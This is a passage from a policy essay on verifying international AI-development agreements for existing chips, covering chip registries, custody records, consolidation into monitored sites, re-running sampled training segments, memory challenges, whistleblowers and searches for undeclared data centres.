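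Inspectors visit a random sample of the registered chips to confirm that the listed owner still has them and has not added them to a powerful unregistered cluster. They also make random visits to data centres to look for clusters missing from the list. Some registered chips could later go back for a retrofit, although Aarne and Petrie do not estimate how many. They would set a low threshold for registration, because listing a chip costs little and makes stricter checks easier to impose later.

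They expect the census to reach high coverage fairly easily. A small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls already require them to keep records. Epoch AI's ownership figures support this, but the 29% of computing power outside the five largest owners still came to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

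The verifier can check the census by comparing it with production:

unaccounted for = produced − registered − verifiably destroyed

Several companies in different countries hold records on Nvidia's chips. TSMC knows how many processors it made, the memory manufacturers know how many stacks they shipped, and server makers know where they sent the finished machines. A false figure from one company would conflict with the others' records. The check is weaker for a chip such as Huawei's Ascend 950PR, because the designer and the manufacturer are both Chinese and an American verifier would have few independent records to compare.

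If the production total is uncertain by 1%, about 320,000 of the roughly 32 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 could be missing without anyone noticing. That is more than 150 times the number of accelerators DeepSeek used to train V3.

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming chips, although the best ones are not dramatically slower for AI than data centre chips. They argue that inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice a state or large company buying enough of them for a big cluster. They think the amount of unregistered data centre chips could fall to a level comparable with other marginal sources of computing power, such as gaming chips, but not to zero.

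### Inspection and chain of custody

The right serial number on a label is weak evidence of a chip's identity, because the owner could have moved the label to a broken or slower chip. An attestation from the chip itself is better evidence, and an H100 can produce one. For chips that can't, an inspector could run a short speed test on a random sample.

Once inspectors have confirmed where a chip is, the verifier needs a continuous record of its movements, called a chain of custody. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed rules for this in a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Cankaya does. Their treaty would halt the development of more capable AI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what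 DeepSeek used for V3, and require approval for runs above 10²². They describe these thresholds as best guesses.

Each country would submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where available. An owner who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, whose inspectors could watch the move.

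Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. Without these checks, owners could report working chips as broken and divert them. For example, if 5% of a million accelerators failed each year and the owners reported 5.5%, they could divert 5,000 working accelerators a year, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

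The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses similar methods to track nuclear material. According to Scher and colleagues, it has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide. If inspectors sealed every AI server, twenty million H100s in eight-chip servers would need at least 2.5 million seals, over 100 times the IAEA's total. Inspectors would therefore have good reason to seal or watch whole rooms instead where they can.

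Custody records show that a chip has stayed in a declared building. They do not show what it did there.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

Chips would be easier to inspect if they were in fewer places. The draft treaty requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident. Two eight-chip H100 servers would be exactly at the limit, which is allowed, but a single server with eight B200s would exceed it.

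The threshold covers chips in the same building, chips that work together on a job, and chips in separate servers with more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between them. An owner therefore could not avoid it by splitting a cluster between two rooms.

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which could break the training limit soonest and are the easiest to find. The times in the table assume that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed.

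| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for finding such clusters | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

The timetable conflicts with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate all covered clusters. Two years seems more realistic for the smallest clusters. More seriously, the table also shows that a cluster of 1,000 chips might escape detection yet could exceed the training limit in less than two weeks.

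Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras on site. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to a shared facility, but they would keep ownership and could use the chips remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could encourage the move with cheap electricity or offer to buy the chips. Continuous inspection of private sites has precedents. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

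Consolidation makes the other checks cheaper, since taps and power meters at the edge of one large site can replace equipment at hundreds of small ones. However, the chips still work and remain in the territory of the government that owns or hosts them. If that government expelled the inspectors, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the treaty's training limit within hours. Scher and colleagues point out that consolidated chips are also easier for other countries to watch and, in a crisis, to attack. They regard this as a deterrent, but the host government might refuse to consolidate its chips for the same reason.

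### Switching chips off or destroying them

If the technical body could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off. Inspectors can confirm that the chips are off without relying on the chips themselves, by disconnecting and sealing the power cables and checking that a meter on the supply reads zero. An owner who could otherwise rent out each chip for $60 a day would lose about $2.2 billion in rent by keeping 100,000 of them idle for a year.

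A government that leaves the agreement can restart chips that were idled rather than destroyed. To verify destruction, inspectors could record each chip's identity, watch a machine shred it and issue a certificate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled both its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what a forbidden project requires. Their proposal still keeps existing chips, because running today's models is economically valuable and they think monitoring could work.

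Verified destruction is the strongest check on a legacy chip, but it covers only the chips that owners hand over. A government could destroy 90% of its chips in front of inspectors and keep the rest in an undeclared warehouse.

### Repeating a sample of the declared work

Inspectors can check an owner's account of what its chips have been doing by re-running a sample of the declared work on trusted machines.

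Suppose a developer declares a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 115,000 chip-days. During the run, the developer saves the model at 1,000 evenly spaced points and immediately sends the verifier a hash of each save. The hashes would reveal any later change to the saves. Afterwards, the verifier randomly picks 30 of the 1,000 segments between saves. For each segment, the trusted machines load the model saved at its start, repeat the training up to the next save and compare the results.

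If 10% of the segments were false, 30 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The checks would repeat 3% of the original computation, or about 3,450 chip-days. A cluster of 128 similar chips could finish them in 27 days.

The developer will not want to hand over its model and data, and the verifier will not trust machines that the developer controls. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster that both sides secure. The verifier supplies and operates the computers and physically protects them from tampering. The developer controls the space around them, where it supervises the operators, searches them for storage devices when they leave, and blocks radio signals. The cluster can take in a large amount of data, but the developer limits its output to little more than a verdict.

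Nobody has yet shown that rival governments would both accept such a facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues say that building trusted clusters remains a challenge.

### Why exact repetition is hard

Running the same program on the same data does not always give the same answer, because computers round numbers. The 16-bit format that many AI models use cannot represent 2,049, so a chip that adds 1 to 2,048 rounds the result back to 2,048. Adding another 1 gives 2,048 again, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050.

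An accelerator adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software version, how many chips share the work and how many requests the server handles at once. A different order can change the result, usually by a tiny amount. But when a language model gives two possible next words almost equal probability, a tiny difference can change which one it outputs, and that may change the rest of the answer. In training, each step builds on the last, so the differences accumulate. The verifier therefore repeats short segments from saved points instead of the whole run.

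The owner therefore has to log much more than the inputs and results. For training, the log must include the starting parameters, the code, the data in the order the model processed them, the random numbers and the regular checkpoints. For inference, it must include the exact version of the model, the prompt, the random numbers that guided the choice of words and the other requests in the same batch. Both logs must also include the chip type, the software versions and how the work was divided between chips.

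Saved checkpoints take up a lot of space. With a common training method, each one needs about 12 bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints of a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 1.2 petabytes.

One solution is software that always adds numbers in the same order, but this can slow the work down. The trusted cluster would also have to reproduce the original chip's arithmetic, most simply by using the same type of chip. An American verifier checking work from an Ascend 910C might therefore need Ascend chips in its own trusted cluster, even though it distrusts their maker. It could imitate their arithmetic on other hardware, but that would probably be much slower.

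The other solution is to accept results that are close enough, but this gives a cheat some freedom. For example, a developer could skip the training and invent a series of saves so close together that the change across each segment fell within the permitted error. Baker and colleagues note that a prover might be able to fake results it never computed, and they list how to test for code and data designed to do this as an open problem.

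### What a successful repetition leaves open

A matching result shows that the declared inputs lead to the declared output, but not when the work took place or on which chips. A developer could present last year's training run as this month's work while its chips did something else. To prevent this, the verifier could supply a fresh random number at the start of each run and require the developer to use it to set the order of the training data. An old run would not match the new order.

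The developer could also exaggerate how long the work took. If a job needs 60 days of chip time and the developer declares 100, the other 40 can be used for undeclared work. The trusted cluster can measure how quickly the job should run, but a large cluster loses time to communication and faults, so the verifier would have to allow some margin.

Re-execution can't reveal work that the owner leaves out of the log, so the verifier also needs compute accounting.

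### Filling the memory with random data

A memory challenge tests whether an accelerator is holding undeclared data. The verifier fills the chip's memory with random data, which the owner cannot compress, and then requests the contents of randomly chosen blocks. If the owner has kept a tenth of the memory for a hidden model, each request has a 10% chance of hitting a missing block, and 44 requests have a 99% chance of hitting at least one missing block.

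The owner could keep the missing blocks elsewhere, such as in the host's memory, and fetch them when the verifier asks, so the verifier has to time the answers. But ordinary delays could hide the short time it takes to fetch one block. A better test is to send a fresh random number and require a checksum that depends on both that number and every block in memory.

An H100 can read its own 80 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds at peak speed. If 8 of those gigabytes are in the host's memory instead, fetching them over PCIe takes at least 125 milliseconds. But another H100 in the same server could supply them over NVLink in about 18 milliseconds, while the first chip was still reading the rest. The verifier therefore has to challenge all eight accelerators in the server at the same time, so that none has spare capacity to help another. These times assume peak rates, so a real time limit would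 have to come from tests on honest servers of the same model.

The random data also has to come from the verifier. If the server produced it from a short formula, the owner could store the formula and recreate each block on request. Sending 640 gigabytes over one network link at 50 gigabytes a second takes about 13 seconds.

This test works on legacy chips because it does not rely on trustworthy firmware. The owner's software can run it, since no software can produce the correct answer in time without access to the data. A correct answer shows that the server has the memory its owner declared and that the accelerators held little else at that moment. The test could also help inspectors detect dummy chips during a count.

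The result applies only to the period of the test. While the random data is arriving, the owner can copy a hidden training job to a storage drive and reload it when the test ends. Frequent tests would slow the hidden job only as much as they slowed permitted work. To prevent the owner from saving the job elsewhere, the verifier would also have to fill or remove the server's other storage and control its network connections.

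A more useful version might keep random data in the unused part of the memory while a declared model runs, and check at unpredictable times that the data is still there. Training a model with a common method needs about eight times as much memory per parameter as running it in a 16-bit format. A server with little free memory beyond what the declared model needs could not also hold much of a training job. The owner would lose some flexibility, because inference servers also use spare memory to handle more users at once.

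### Evidence from people

The people who build and run AI systems may know about violations that no inspector has found. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. The draft treaty would ban retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel confidentiality contracts that stop them from reporting, and offer asylum to them and their families.

A large project has many potential informants. DeepSeek's paper on V3 lists 199 authors. If each person in a secret project of that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the sampling formula gives an 86% chance of at least one report. For a team of 30, the chance would be 26%.

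But the probabilities are unlikely to be independent. A government would choose loyal staff, isolate them and tell most of them as little as possible. A technician who installs servers may never learn what the servers are for. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved.

Interviews let inspectors question people who would not come forward on their own. Inspectors can ask different employees about the same events and look for contradictions. Scher and colleagues would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and track where they work now. The group estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so the task is manageable. However, its draft allows the researcher's home government to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and a witness is unlikely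 to reveal a state secret in front of an official from that state. Better lie detection might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's consent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these agencies could look for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour, front companies that buy equipment, and unexplained buildings in satellite images. The IAEA has used intelligence from its member states, including in its investigations of Iran and North Korea.

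An intelligence agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, so other countries may have to either trust its claim or ignore it. Intelligence is therefore most useful for deciding where to inspect.

### What existing hardware allows

Three assessments appear to differ on how soon verification could work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the most optimistic, says that inspectors could count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology, if governments let them in.

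In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford and other institutions, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that if states adopted rules on data centre computations today, they could not verify compliance. They think verification would be possible after five years of serious effort. States would have to install simple verification devices in data centres and build a data centre, verified by both sides, for analysing confidential evidence.

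In the RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues do not set a date. They think the methods relying on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that the technical methods need much more research.

Much of the difference arises because the groups asked different questions. MIRI's "almost immediately" refers to finding and watching chips. To check how owners use them, MIRI suggests logging the chips' activity and re-running a fraction of it on mutually trusted hardware, which does not yet exist. The 2024 MIRI report being summarised says most of the methods it covers need years of research.

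The assumptions differ too. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres without losing much efficiency, and that an agreement must cover secret military work. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a verifier with this narrower aim could ignore many small sites.

Inspectors could therefore start counting chips in known data centres within weeks of an agreement, but strong evidence about what the chips compute would probably take years to obtain. The 2024 report argues that greater access can often make up for missing technology. This is plausible for a commercial data centre that accepts resident inspectors, but much less so for a military one.

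### Whether older chips have to rely on these methods

Scher and colleagues claim that current chips have such limited security that gathering them in monitored sites is the only feasible alternative to destroying them all. This is convincing for the first few months, because sensors and network taps are useless until the verifier knows where the chips are, and a firmware update would not reach chips whose owners refused it.

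The claim is weaker for later years. Scher and colleagues think a retrofit could take only one to two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips. Petrie and Aarne expected their system to take two to four years, but they made that estimate before work on flexHEG projects stopped. On either estimate, a registry would be the first stage of a retrofit as well as an alternative to one.

Checks on how chips are used also work poorly without any external devices. Re-execution tests a log that the owner wrote, and the owner can leave out whatever it wants to hide unless a tap or sensor keeps an independent record. But a tap around a pod or a power meter for a whole building could provide this record, so not every chip needs its own device.

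Verifiers have to rely on counting, inspection and custody for evidence of where older chips are. The most credible way to check what the chips are doing is to combine re-execution with a few devices at the edge of each site. An agreement could omit these devices only if it kept the chips switched off or accepted weaker evidence from inspectors and informants.

### Undeclared sites

A government that wants to cheat will avoid the chips that inspectors are watching. More generally, Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will exploit that part. For a well-monitored fleet, this is likely to be the search for undeclared chips, which a module on a declared chip cannot help with, however secure the module is.

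Large sites are the easiest to find. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 100,000 H100s use around 125 megawatts, not counting cooling, which requires power lines and substations visible in satellite images. Ten thousand use about 12.5 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably still find them. One thousand use 1.25 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building might also need.

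A cheat could also hide chips inside a site that already uses a lot of electricity. A large aluminium smelter can draw several hundred megawatts, so 10,000 H100s would increase its electricity use by only a few per cent. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to all such plants. A visit would probably show whether a site was hiding chips, because racks of servers and their cooling equipment are hard to mistake for anything else.

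*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and improvements in distributed training could let several small ones act as one large one, whereas only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. This is a strong argument for tracking chips that have yet to leave the factory, but for legacy chips the verifier has to reconstruct past movements from old records, some of which smugglers have falsified. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

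When evidence points to a particular building, the draft treaty allows a challenge inspection. The host country must grant access within 24 hours, and until then officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. The search matters because 1,000 H100s fit in 125 servers, which a lorry or two could carry away overnight.

But the treaty's executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. A refusal would look suspicious but would not reveal what was in the building.

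Aarne and Petrie accept that it would be very hard to prove that no secret government data centres exist. The verifier can only establish that a large one is unlikely, by showing that few chips are missing from the records and that nobody has found signs of a suitable site. This evidence is more reassuring if a violation would require many chips.

That number is falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. Their threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 5 after one year and below 1 after three to maintain the same assurance. This is the main reason their treaty would also restrict research on AI algorithms, which is even harder to verify than the use of chips. The hidden chips would wear out far too slowly to offset the improvement in algorithms. If 5% failed each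 year, more than three-quarters would still work after five years.
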